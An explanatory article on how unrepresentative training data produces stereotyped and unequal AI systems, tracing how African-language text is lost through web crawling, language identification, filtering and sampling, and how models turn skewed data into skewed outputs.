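# Unrepresentative training data: how it produces stereotypes and unequal AI systems, with evidence from African languages and populations

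## What it means for training data to be unrepresentative

Training data is the text, images, speech or records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns patterns. A chatbot learns from web pages and books, an image generator from captioned pictures, and a credit-scoring system from old loan files. These collections contain far more data from some groups than from others. English speakers have put vastly more text online than speakers of Yoruba or Amharic, and hospitals keep records only of the people who reach them. Researchers call such data unrepresentative. This is often a technical fault, but people disagree about what the data should represent.

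"Bias" also has more than one meaning. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found that some AI researchers use the word for a social wrong and others for a statistical setting that an engineer can tune. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable convention, in which bias is a measured skew and fairness is the standard someone uses to judge it.

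### How a model learns, and where people choose

A model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. During training, a program feeds it an example, compares its output with the answer in the data, and shifts the values slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this millions or billions of times. The usual goal is a low average error. A group that supplies one example in a hundred has roughly a hundredth of the weight in that average, so a model can do badly on the group and still have a very low average error.

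*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the choices an imaginary team makes when building a system to approve loans. The team might collect records on everyone in the state, on past applicants, or on people with credit cards, and each choice brings in different people. It also decides what to record, such as debts, income and occupation, and which fact to use as the label, the answer the model learns to predict. Of 1,000 records, it might use 600 to train the model, 100 to compare versions and 300 for a final test. The finished model gives a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off for refusing a loan. The people who then apply may not resemble the people in the records.

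A system that writes text or draws pictures passes through a longer chain:

- **Collection.** Developers gather material in bulk, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages in which English far outweighs any African language.
- **Filtering.** Software throws out spam, duplicates and pages in unwanted or unrecognised languages.
- **Labelling.** Workers tag images, transcribe speech and rate answers.
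- **Pretraining.** The model learns from the bulk data, in the case of text by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one).
- **Post-training.** Developers tune the model toward the behaviour they want, using sample answers and ratings.
- **Testing.** Developers score the model on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or images with known answers.
- **Deployment.** A company or agency puts the system in front of the public.

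Skew can enter at any of these stages, and a skewed test set can hide a model's failures. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks. Suresh and Guttag point out that good scores on these benchmarks therefore hid the failures that the Gender Shades audit later exposed.

### Three ways for data to go wrong

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Three arise while people are making the dataset, and these three need different remedies.

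Representation bias means that a group makes up a smaller or less varied part of the data than of the people the system will be used on. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, came from the United States, compared with 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan.

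Historical bias occurs when data accurately records an unequal world. For example, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture which words appear together in text, place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. This can happen even when there is no sampling error.

Measurement bias occurs when data are a poor stand-in for what a developer wants to measure. For example, a developer who wants to predict crime usually has data on arrests instead. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American courts that relied on such stand-ins, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

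Whether more data helps depends on the cause of the bias. In a hypothetical scenario from Suresh and Guttag, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague is building a system to rate job candidates from their CVs, using human assessors' scores as labels, and it gives women lower scores than men. He also adds data on many more women, but the system's ratings don't change because the same assessors scored the new candidates.

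Let X stand for people's true characteristics and Y for the true outcome. A sampling function s picks some people out of the population, and two measuring functions, r and t, turn X and Y into recorded proxies X′ and Y′. The designer wants the model to learn the relation between X and Y, but it learns the relation between X′ and Y′ instead. Collecting more records in the same way changes only s. If r or t distorts the data, it distorts every new record in the same way. If the inequality already exists in X and Y across the whole population, a larger sample reproduces it more accurately.

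Chief executives are an example of this last case. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, according to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same work. A sample of twenty of those executives might contain no women, or three, and gathering more data would only bring the share of women closer to 5%. A developer can counter historical bias by deliberately over-sampling women, but unlike gathering more data, this requires somebody to decide first what share the data should show.

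A dataset can match the proportions of the population and still have representation bias. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults in a medical dataset and 5% of the patients, the model still has less data to learn from about them than about other adults. A small group may therefore need to make up a larger share of the dataset than of the population.

Whether historical bias exists in a dataset depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a task-relevant variable depending on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not". Someone who takes records at face value will treat a gap between groups as a legitimate difference, while someone who assumes that the groups do not really differ will treat the same gap as a sign of injustice or bad measurement.

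### Representative of what?

"Representative" has never had one meaning. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word through more than a century of statistics and find it used for a typical case, for a miniature that matches the population's proportions, and for coverage, in which every relevant group appears in sufficient numbers. In practice, someone assembling a dataset of people could try to represent the web as it stands, the population the system will serve, or a world that somebody judges fair.

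Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw 100 doctors for use in an African country where 35% of doctors are women. *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region* (Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was the average for the World Health Organization's African Region in 2022.

If the pictures are meant to represent the population, 35 of them should show women. That figure goes out of date quickly, though, as it was 28% in 2018.

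If the target is a fair world, the answer might be 50, an equal split. It might also be another number, because people who agree that the present is unjust may disagree about the remedy.

If the target is the web, the answer is whatever online pictures show, which is probably fewer than 35. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Images with American workforce statistics for 685 occupations, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The workforce averaged 0.08 and the images 0.15, about twice as far from balance. We can't apply this American average across many occupations to one profession in another country. A collection drawn mostly from places where more doctors are women could even show too many women, while including few people who look like the country's own doctors.

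The choice of target also determines which of two systems counts as worse. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) ask users to declare a target share for each group before generating images, then score the images by summing the squared gaps between the actual and intended shares. They apply this measure to skin tone, but the same arithmetic works for gender. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 98 men among 100 surgeons. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), 82% of the pictures of doctors and surgeons showed women. Against the target of 35% women, the nearly all-male set scores 0.22 and the mostly female set 0.44, so the nearly all-male set is closer. Against a 50% target, the scores are 0.46 and 0.20, so the mostly female set is closer.

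Which generator is more biased therefore depends on the target they are compared against. However, both sets are far from either target, so disagreement about which target is right doesn't justify either generator's results.

The population target is most defensible when pictures are meant to inform, as in a report on the medical workforce. Its weakness is that it treats the present as a standard. Chasalow and Levy recall a dispute over American life insurance after the Civil War, when insurers assumed that death rates from the era of slavery would continue. African Americans and their allies replied that emancipation had broken the link between past and future, and that equal treatment was a right even if the insurers' tables were accurate. The argument over shares matters much less for a system that diagnoses illness. Patients need it to work equally well for each group, which Smith and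 colleagues call performance parity, and that requires enough data on everyone.

### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

A stereotype is a widespread generalisation that ties an attribute to a social group, whether or not it is true of a particular individual. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts flattering and neutral generalisations as well as hostile ones, such as the idea of Asian Americans as a "model minority". A stereotype may be visible only across many outputs. One picture of a male surgeon is unobjectionable, but 98 in a row suggest that surgeons are men.

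Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that stereotypes, demeans or erases it. Erasure includes leaving people out and blurring real differences between groups. Allocative harm occurs when someone wrongly gives or withholds a resource, service or opportunity, such as a loan or a job.

The same system can cause both allocative and representational harm. Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that disproportionately displayed advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. The harm is allocative if a lender sees the advertisements and rejects an applicant because of them. Even if no lender sees them, the search engine has caused representational harm by repeating a racial stereotype to everyone who searched for the name.

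Allocative harm is easier to count, and sceptics can fairly ask what a stereotyped picture does to anyone. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this kind of effect by having 423 Americans use Google to look up occupations, some searching for pictures and others for written descriptions. Those who searched for pictures then associated occupations with gender more strongly. The study concerned search results, not AI-generated images, but both plausibly affect beliefs in the same way. This experiment is better evidence than the definition given by Corvi and colleagues, who hold that an output reproducing a harmful social hierarchy entrenches it at the moment of generation, with effects on belief possibly following later. Their definition seems too quick because it assumes the harm without checking for it.

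### Why Africa is a demanding test

Nearly every assumption behind current data collection fits Africa poorly. *Language Diversity* (2025) reports that the continent has over 2,000 languages and more than 1.5 billion people, while *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives a lower count of 1,500 to 2,000 languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) notes that these languages belong to several unrelated families, including Niger-Congo, Afroasiatic and Nilo-Saharan. What a model learns from one language may therefore be of little use for another.

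Most African languages are what researchers call low-resource languages, which have little usable digital data, however many people speak them. Amharic, for example, is described as low-resource in the research literature even though it is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 research papers and found no agreed definition of the term. Some papers defined it by the amount of data, and others by money and politics, a shortage of experts and devices, or whether speakers have any say in what developers build.

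The mismatch is greater for the many African languages used mainly in conversation, song and broadcast. Some have hardly any written form, and a pipeline that begins by downloading web pages will find almost nothing in these languages. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues that mainly oral languages often have rich audio archives, but that the tools need large amounts of text. On this view, the scarcity is partly a result of how data is collected.

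*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) attributes the shortage of text in African languages partly to colonial suppression of those languages, to governments that kept the colonial ranking of languages after independence, and to weak language policy since. The shortage is therefore a representation bias that stems partly from historical bias. More text would help a model handle Hausa, but it would not change which language Nigerian courts and universities write in, and so would not change what kinds of Hausa text there are to collect.

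African languages differ too much to be treated as a single category of data. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, reports that researchers group low-resource languages together and overlook differences in grammar, spelling marks and available tools. The amount of text also varies. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) collected text in 40 African languages and had about fourteen times as much Hausa as Bambara (1.54 billion tokens against 109 million). Yoruba has over 50 million speakers and counts as high-resource by African standards, but language models still have trouble with its tones.

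The 35% figure for women among the region's doctors is an average across very different countries. In the region's richer countries, the share is 52%. *The evolution of the medical workforce in Cape Verde since independence* found 218 women among 401 doctors, or 54%. *Access to non-pecuniary benefits* reported a 2002–2004 survey in Chad that put women at 11% of physicians, though that figure is old. An image generator that made exactly 35% of its African doctors women would match the regional average but, on these figures, would not reflect either Cape Verde or Chad.

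## How African languages are lost between the web and the dataset

A model can learn from a page in Hausa (a language of northern Nigeria and Niger) or Chichewa (the most widely spoken language of Malawi) only if somebody writes the page and puts it online and a crawler downloads it. Software then has to label its language correctly, accept its quality, keep it when removing duplicates, and sample it often enough to affect what the model learns. Pages drop out at every step, for different reasons.

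### Writing, publishing and crawling

In Senegal, much of the loss happens before any text reaches the web. More than 80% of Senegalese people speak Wolof, but whole generations were taught only in French, as Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) describe in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. A bilingual programme now reaches 7,325 of the country's 11,181 elementary schools, but it is recent and doesn't extend to secondary schools. Few speakers follow the official spelling of their language, so social media posts are inconsistent and hard for software to process. Many people who attended Quranic schools write Wolof or Pulaar in Ajami, an Arabic-based script, while digital platforms mostly use Latin letters. Joola speakers rarely write their language and instead use it on local radio.

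African languages account for 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, or fewer than 6 in every 10,000, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026) by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria laboratory that builds datasets and models for 40 African languages. Common Crawl recognises only 28 of the more than 2,000 African languages.

That share is probably less exact than it looks. If it rests on the archive's own labels, it leaves out pages in any African language beyond the 28 and includes English pages mislabelled as Hausa. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, warned that most statistics about languages on the web have this weakness. Even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be just over half of one percent.

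African English is scarce too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up where 175,000 pages in C4 were hosted. C4 is an English dataset that Google researchers made from one Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages. Many Nigerian sites use data centres abroad, so this is an undercount, but nearly all would have to do so to explain a gap of more than three thousand to one.

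Web crawlers miss some pages that are online. They mostly follow links from pages they already have, so they can easily overlook a site with few incoming links. When volunteers gave Common Crawl lists of African sites in 2025, the next crawl collected far more African pages.

### Giving the page a language label

Few web pages reliably state their language, so developers use language identification software to label them automatically. Most identifiers in large-scale use count short runs of characters. The program learns from sample texts how often each run occurs in each language, then gives a new page the best-fitting label and a confidence score. More powerful neural networks exist, but they are too slow and expensive to run over the whole web, according to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open dataset in over 1,000 languages.

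The Pretoria team gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English. Hausa has a tradition of writing in Ajami, a form of Arabic script, which may explain why some Hausa pages are labelled as Arabic. Anyone who selects Hausa or Chichewa text by its label will miss these pages.

When a page is in a language that the identifier does not support, software either drops the page or labels it as a related language that is supported, as Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) point out in *AFROSCOPE*. Mislabeling damages the data for both languages. In mC4, a multilingual dataset from Common Crawl, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

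*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem for rare languages. For each language ℓ, an identifier in effect multiplies P(X | ℓ), the probability of seeing the text X if the page is in that language, by P(ℓ), how common the language is to begin with. It then labels the page with the language that has the largest product.

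Suppose English makes up 40% of pages and a rare language one page in a million, and that a text fits the rare language a hundred times better. With likelihoods of 10⁻⁴ for English and 10⁻² for the rare language, the products are:

- English: 10⁻⁴ × 0.40 = 4 × 10⁻⁵
- Rare language: 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸

English wins by a factor of 4,000, in spite of the evidence in the text.

The usual remedy is to train the language identifier on similar amounts of text from every language, so that it treats them all as about equally common. Caswell and colleagues at Google did this for 1,629 languages and got excellent scores on test data. But when they ran a similar identifier, covering 224 languages, on about 100 billion web documents, most of the resulting collections were unusable.

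### A small error rate on a very large web

Suppose a crawl holds 1 billion pages, and 10,000 of them are in the language a developer wants. The language identifier finds 95% of those (its recall) and wrongly gives the same label to 0.1% of all other pages (its false-positive rate). Even with these seemingly good rates, the developer gets 9,500 correct pages and about a million wrong ones, so under 1% of the selected pages are in the right language.

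Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. If x is the language's share of the web, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

where precision is the share of selected pages that are correct. Here x is 0.00001, r is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.0094. Better recall hardly helps, since finding all 10,000 pages would only raise precision to 0.0099. To make even half of the selection correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one page in 100,000.

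For many of the less common languages in Google's crawl, human judges found that only around 5% of the text was in the right language. Half of the "Oromo" collection was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because fragments of that word, such as "ess" and "sa", are very common in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia. The "Fula" collection was full of web addresses. A clean Nigerian Pidgin collection is exceptionally hard to build by this method because Pidgin is so close to English and English is so common online.

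Caswell and colleagues found that a larger neural network raised the median precision of their collections from 5.5% to 71.2%, but few developers will use that much computation on billions of pages. An option that needs less computation is to search where the language is more common. Dent and colleagues argue that identifiers should use context, such as where a page comes from. If 10,000 of 100,000 pages from Malawian sites were in Chichewa, the identifier from the example above would return 9,500 correct pages and only 90 wrong ones. CLD2, an older identifier, accepts hints such as a site's domain name, but the newer ones that most developers have built into their pipelines cannot easily do so. Relying on location would also miss whatever Malawians publish on foreign platforms, which may be most of what they publish online.

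### How well identifiers do on African languages

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) tested language identifiers on real web text. More than eighty volunteers went through documents from two Common Crawl crawls and an existing multilingual dataset, highlighting the passages written in languages they knew. After cleaning, this gave 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. The team then ran eight identifiers (AfroLID, CLD2, CLD3, fastText, FUN-LangID, GlotLID, OpenLID-v2 and pyFranc) on these lines and on five other test sets.

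The main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if an identifier both finds most of a language's text and rarely labels other text as that language. On the CommonLID lines, counting only the languages each identifier supports, CLD2 scored 79.3, GlotLID 68.6 and AfroLID, which specialises in African languages, 43.5. GlotLID had scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. The two test sets contain different languages, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of clean text, but clean text clearly makes identifiers look better than they are.

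For African languages, the fairest comparison pools all six test sets and keeps only the languages that AfroLID, FUN-LangID and GlotLID all support. GlotLID scored 88.7, FUN-LangID 73.5 and AfroLID 71.8. GlotLID's false-positive rate was 0.02%, compared with 0.7% for AfroLID. Even 0.02% is too high for a rare language, because in the example of a billion pages it would add about 200,000 wrong pages to the 9,500 correct ones.

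Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tried four OpenAI chatbot models on a smaller sample. The best, GPT-5, came within two points of GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, but on African languages it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since GPT-5's release in 2025, but using one to sort billions of web pages by language would be very expensive.

CommonLID has a selection problem, which its makers admit. Three existing identifiers selected most of the documents that volunteers saw, because no volunteer could search random web pages for a rare language. Text that no identifier recognises therefore had little chance of being included, and the same three identifiers were among the eight tested. Dent and colleagues describe the whole field as circular in this way, because test sets cover the kinds of text that identifiers already handle.

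Coverage is also very uneven, with 16,455 lines of Hausa but 168 of Igbo, four of Zulu, two of Nigerian Pidgin and none of Chichewa. The Pretoria team, which helped to build CommonLID, says that much of Africa's missing data "was never missing" but mislabelled. CommonLID supports the weaker claim that identifiers often mislabel African text. It cannot show how much mislabelled text the archives hold, because its method tends to leave out the text needed to measure this.

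Kwon and colleagues describe AfroScope, a project to widen coverage. Its training data spans 640 African languages, probably the most of any language identification project, but still under a third of the continent's languages. Its identifiers first use a general model to label the language of a text. If that label belongs to a group of languages the model often confuses, a second model trained on those groups assigns the final label. The best version scored 97.9 on AfroScope's own test of all 640 languages, compared with 71.9 for GlotLID. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 117 African languages, the gap was much smaller, with AfroScope scoring 77.9 and GlotLID 74.0.

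Kwon and colleagues also report a score of 90.5 for AfroLID on CommonLID, about double its score in the original CommonLID evaluation. The likely reason is that they tested it only on the roughly 10,700 sentences in African languages, whereas the original test included English, Russian, Uzbek and many others. AfroLID can only label text as an African language (or one used in Africa), so it has to mislabel most of the rest. A high score on African text alone is therefore weak evidence of how an identifier will perform on a raw crawl, where nearly all the text is in other languages.

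In its own pipeline, the Pretoria team keeps a page only if AfroLID and GlotLID agree on its language, to avoid false matches. This cut a shortlist of 892,000 pages to 109,062. Agreement between two identifiers is good evidence that a label is right, but the rule also discards a real Chichewa page whenever either one makes a mistake. It completely excludes 114 of the 515 languages that AfroLID supports, because GlotLID has no label for them.

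### What auditors found in finished datasets

For years, developers released multilingual datasets without anyone reading much of them. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large check. Fifty-one volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen collections contained no correct text, and in 87, less than half of the sample was usable. Collections for African languages were the worst of any region. In CCAligned, a dataset of sentence pairs for training translation systems, the samples for Fula, Wolof and Tswana contained no correct pairs, and most of the lines were not language at all.

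The mC4 results show how much African languages differed within a single dataset:

| Language | Sentences in mC4 | Correct | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 billion | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Yoruba | 46,000 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Hausa | 247,000 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Igbo | 93,000 | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Zulu | 555,000 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Shona | 326,000 | 37% | 58% | 5% |

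These estimates are rough because the samples were small and some raters did not speak the language. The volunteers also concentrated on the smallest collections, so the audit does not describe a typical language. But the worst cases were so bad that more careful sampling would hardly change the conclusion.

The problem went unnoticed because a few European languages dominate averages weighted by size. By that measure, 93% of mC4 was correct, compared with 72% when every audited language counts equally. Developers had also tuned and tested their pipelines mainly on large languages.

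A dataset that lists Wolof among its languages gives an impression of progress even if it contains no Wolof, a problem Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing". Someone who trains a model on it and gets poor results may conclude that Wolof is unusually difficult. In the audit, they also compared the data for 21 languages with the quality of a translation model trained on these or similar collections. Translation quality correlated at 0.44 with the share of correct text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with their product, which is roughly the number of correct sentences.

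Cleaning the data afterwards can also remove genuine text. When the auditors applied a stronger language identifier to the noisiest CCAligned collections, the share of correct Lingala rose from 8% to 80% and that of Oromo from 2% to 33%. But both languages lost half of their genuine sentences, leaving collections of about 3,000 and 1,000 sentences, which were probably too small to train anything useful.

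### Filters for quality and decency

A page with the right label still has to pass filters that remove spam, gibberish and pornography. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word. C4's makers used a list first compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets and census data assigned these categories, so they describe writing styles rather than known authors. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist also removed many pages about gay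 and lesbian people, including discussions of same-sex marriage, while machine-translated patents remained in C4.

This study covered only American English, so it does not show what blocklists do to African languages. The filters used to build mC4 also removed pages containing bad words, but the volunteers who audited that dataset read only the text that remained.

Newer pipelines filter more carefully. FineWeb2 tested its filtering rules by training small models on differently filtered versions of the data, and kept the rules that gave the best scores. It ran these tests in nine languages, of which Swahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa, and used formulas to extend the rules to all its other languages.

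One of these rules removes documents whose language the identifier labelled with too little confidence. The cut-off for each language is one standard deviation below its median confidence score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili the best cut-off was around 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Much of that was presumably noise or some other language, since the model improved without it. Some of it must have been real Swahili that the identifier scored low, perhaps because the writer mixed in English or used slang.

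Another rule keeps a document only if it contains at least two of the language's most common words. The software compiles these word lists automatically, largely from Wikipedia, and Penedo and colleagues found that some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words ended up on the lists. The rule probably also removes inconsistently spelled text, because a Wolof post in the writer's own spelling might not contain a single word in its listed form.

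About a third of FineWeb2's roughly 1,900 languages then needed an extra filter, because more than a tenth of the documents in each contained none of the words that distinguish that language from others. In some collections, over 90% of the text came from a larger related language.

### Short texts, duplicates and sampling

The Pretoria team combined its own crawl with the best open collections it could find, including FineWeb2. It began with about 26.6 million documents. Removing around 1 million exact duplicates and another 9 million documents that were too short to use left 16.5 million.

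The length rule removed about nine times as much as deduplication did. The rule is reasonable, because very short texts are hard to label and teach a model little. But it also removes text from the places where many African languages are most actively written. Dent and colleagues note that people increasingly write traditionally unwritten languages on social media and in messages, where texts are short. Some length rules are strict. mC4, for example, only included pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more. In CommonLID, the average line has 213 characters in English, 166 in Hausa and 94 in Yoruba.

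Deduplication does less harm and usually improves the resulting model. FineWeb2's pipeline groups near-identical documents, keeps one from each group and records the group's size. It later repeats some of the kept documents up to ten times, favouring those from group sizes in which few documents failed the quality filters.

The Pretoria team's final dataset contains 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, under 1% of what developers use to train a general-purpose model. Five languages account for two-thirds of the tokens. Afrikaans and Kiswahili alone make up about half, although Afrikaans has far fewer speakers than Hausa. Another 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together make up 0.1% of the dataset.

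A developer now has to decide how often to sample each language during training. Sampling in proportion to size would leave the small languages almost absent. A common remedy is to raise each language's share to a power below one, and Kwon and colleagues use 0.3 for AfroScope's training data. Kiswahili has about 3.5 billion tokens in the Pretoria harvest, while half of the 256 languages have fewer than 100,000. Proportional sampling would draw 35,000 Kiswahili tokens for each token of a language with 100,000. A power of 0.3 cuts that ratio to about 23 to 1. But to use all of the Kiswahili once at that ratio, the developer would have to repeat the smaller language's text some 1,500 times. The model would probably memorise the text, and the repeats would add no new words or facts.

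### The weight of religious text

For many African languages, most of the text that reaches the dataset is scripture. Missionaries and churches have translated the Bible into more than a thousand languages, and the translations are long, correctly labelled and easy to download. Of the 1,868 collections in FineWeb2 (each for one language in one script), 1,320 get more than half of their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

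Language identifiers are part of the cause. Religious text, predominantly from the Bible, makes up 73.1% of the African sentences used to train GlotLID and 94.7% of those used to train AfroLID. An identifier trained on only scripture in a language recognises scripture best, and GlotLID does tend to favour religious pages when it sorts web text. Developers then use the text it selects as training data. FineWeb2's quality filters add to this bias. For languages without a Wikipedia, they base their standard for normal text on GlotLID's training collection, so they may treat an ordinary news report or market notice as abnormal because it doesn't resemble the Bible.

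A model trained on such a collection learns a narrow version of the language. The text repeats the vocabulary of prophets, kings and harvests but contains little about mobile phones, bank loans or malaria tablets. The sentences are formal translations, with few of the abbreviations, jokes and borrowed English or French words that are common in everyday messages. Kwon and colleagues say that this concentration limits how well language identifiers work on web pages, government documents and transcribed speech. The same is probably true of chatbots, though their experiments tested only identification. For Wolof or Pulaar, whose speakers are mostly Muslim, a collection built around the Bible would not even represent the community's own religious writing, much of which is in Ajami.

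Progress is also hard to measure because, for many of the least-resourced languages, the only text available for testing a language identifier comes from the same religious sources as its training text. A high score may then show only that the identifier can recognise the language in another chapter of a book it was trained on.

Leaving the Bible out would be worse for many of these languages, because almost nothing else would remain. AfroScope instead reduced the Bible's share to 53.5% by adding other sources and sampling less from the largest category within each language.

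## How a model turns skewed data into skewed outputs

Because training usually aims for a low average error, each group's errors count in proportion to its share of the dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write this average as a sum over groups:

average error = Σ (n_g / n) × E_g

where n_g is the number of examples from group g, n is the total number of examples, and E_g is the model's error on that group. The adjustments that the program makes to the model's values split up in the same way.

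Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of cases from a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 20% of cases from the other 5%. Its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, which looks low. Cutting the majority's error by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, 19 times as much as the same cut for the minority. Training can even leave the minority worse off. A change that took the majority's error from 2% to 1.5% and the minority's from 20% to 29% would lower the average to 2.875%, so training would keep it.

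A large model with plenty of examples of both groups can often learn both, and the weighting matters most when examples are few or training stops early. A developer could also weight the groups equally. The score in this example would then be 11%, and a one-point gain for either group would count the same. But this requires a group label for each example, which web data rarely has.

Wang and colleagues studied software that learns from human scores to mark short written answers in California's eighth-grade science tests. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. The software therefore learns what an excellent answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers, and it may treat their phrasing as part of what makes an answer right.

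### How co-occurrence becomes association

A group can also be well represented and still appear in a narrow set of contexts. Language models learn these contexts because they are useful for prediction. The usual training penalty is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "he" follows a phrase such as "the engineer said that" in 80% of cases and "she" in 20%, the average penalty is

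−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

where q is now the probability of "he". This is lowest when q is 0.8, so a model that learns perfectly reproduces the 80/20 split. Nothing in the penalty distinguishes a fact about engineers from a habit of the people who write about them.

Image models learn associations in a similar way. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training moves a picture's list closer to its own caption's list and further from the lists for other captions. If captions containing "thief" mostly accompany pictures of men, the list for "thief" ends up closer to the lists for pictures of men in general. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text component to interpret prompts, so it can pick up CLIP's associations as well as those in its own training pictures.

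Until recently, researchers had to guess at what was in such models' training images, because no one had labelled the people in a web-scale image collection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl. Their software drew 276 million boxes around people, of which about 200 million were large enough to label by apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity. They trained the labelling software on samples labelled by three AI models, keeping mainly the images on which all three agreed.

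About 42% of the labelled boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race or ethnicity for more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared the people in them with the people in the whole dataset. The share of men was 57% higher than expected, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, about three times the expected figure. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

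These figures describe captions, not who commits crimes. A caption with the word "murder" may be about a victim, a detective or an actor. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 648 images, the software agreed with people about race and ethnicity almost as well as the people agreed with each other, but the people often disagreed. The software was trained for each ethnic label on images whose captions mentioned related countries and terms. If captions that name Middle Eastern countries come largely from war reporting, the software may have learned to associate the Middle Eastern label with news photographs, which would inflate the label's link to crime. But better labels probably wouldn't eliminate an effect as large as a tripling.

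The dataset also links groups with particular topics. The topics most distinctive of Black men include basketball, assault and injury, and population growth. For Black women, they include gymnastics, skin and beauty, and poverty and hunger. White people are linked to more general parts of life, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. An AI model wrote the image descriptions used in this analysis, so some of the stereotyping could come from that model rather than the dataset.

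### How well the data predicts the model

To see whether these patterns carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues measured gender skew in the data and in two models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They did this for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", most of them from the list used in Guilbeault and colleagues' study of online images. For the data, they took the images captioned with each word that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women.

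Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict the second measure from the first. For CLIP, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for 64% and 63%. They summarize these results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from how often words and genders appear together.

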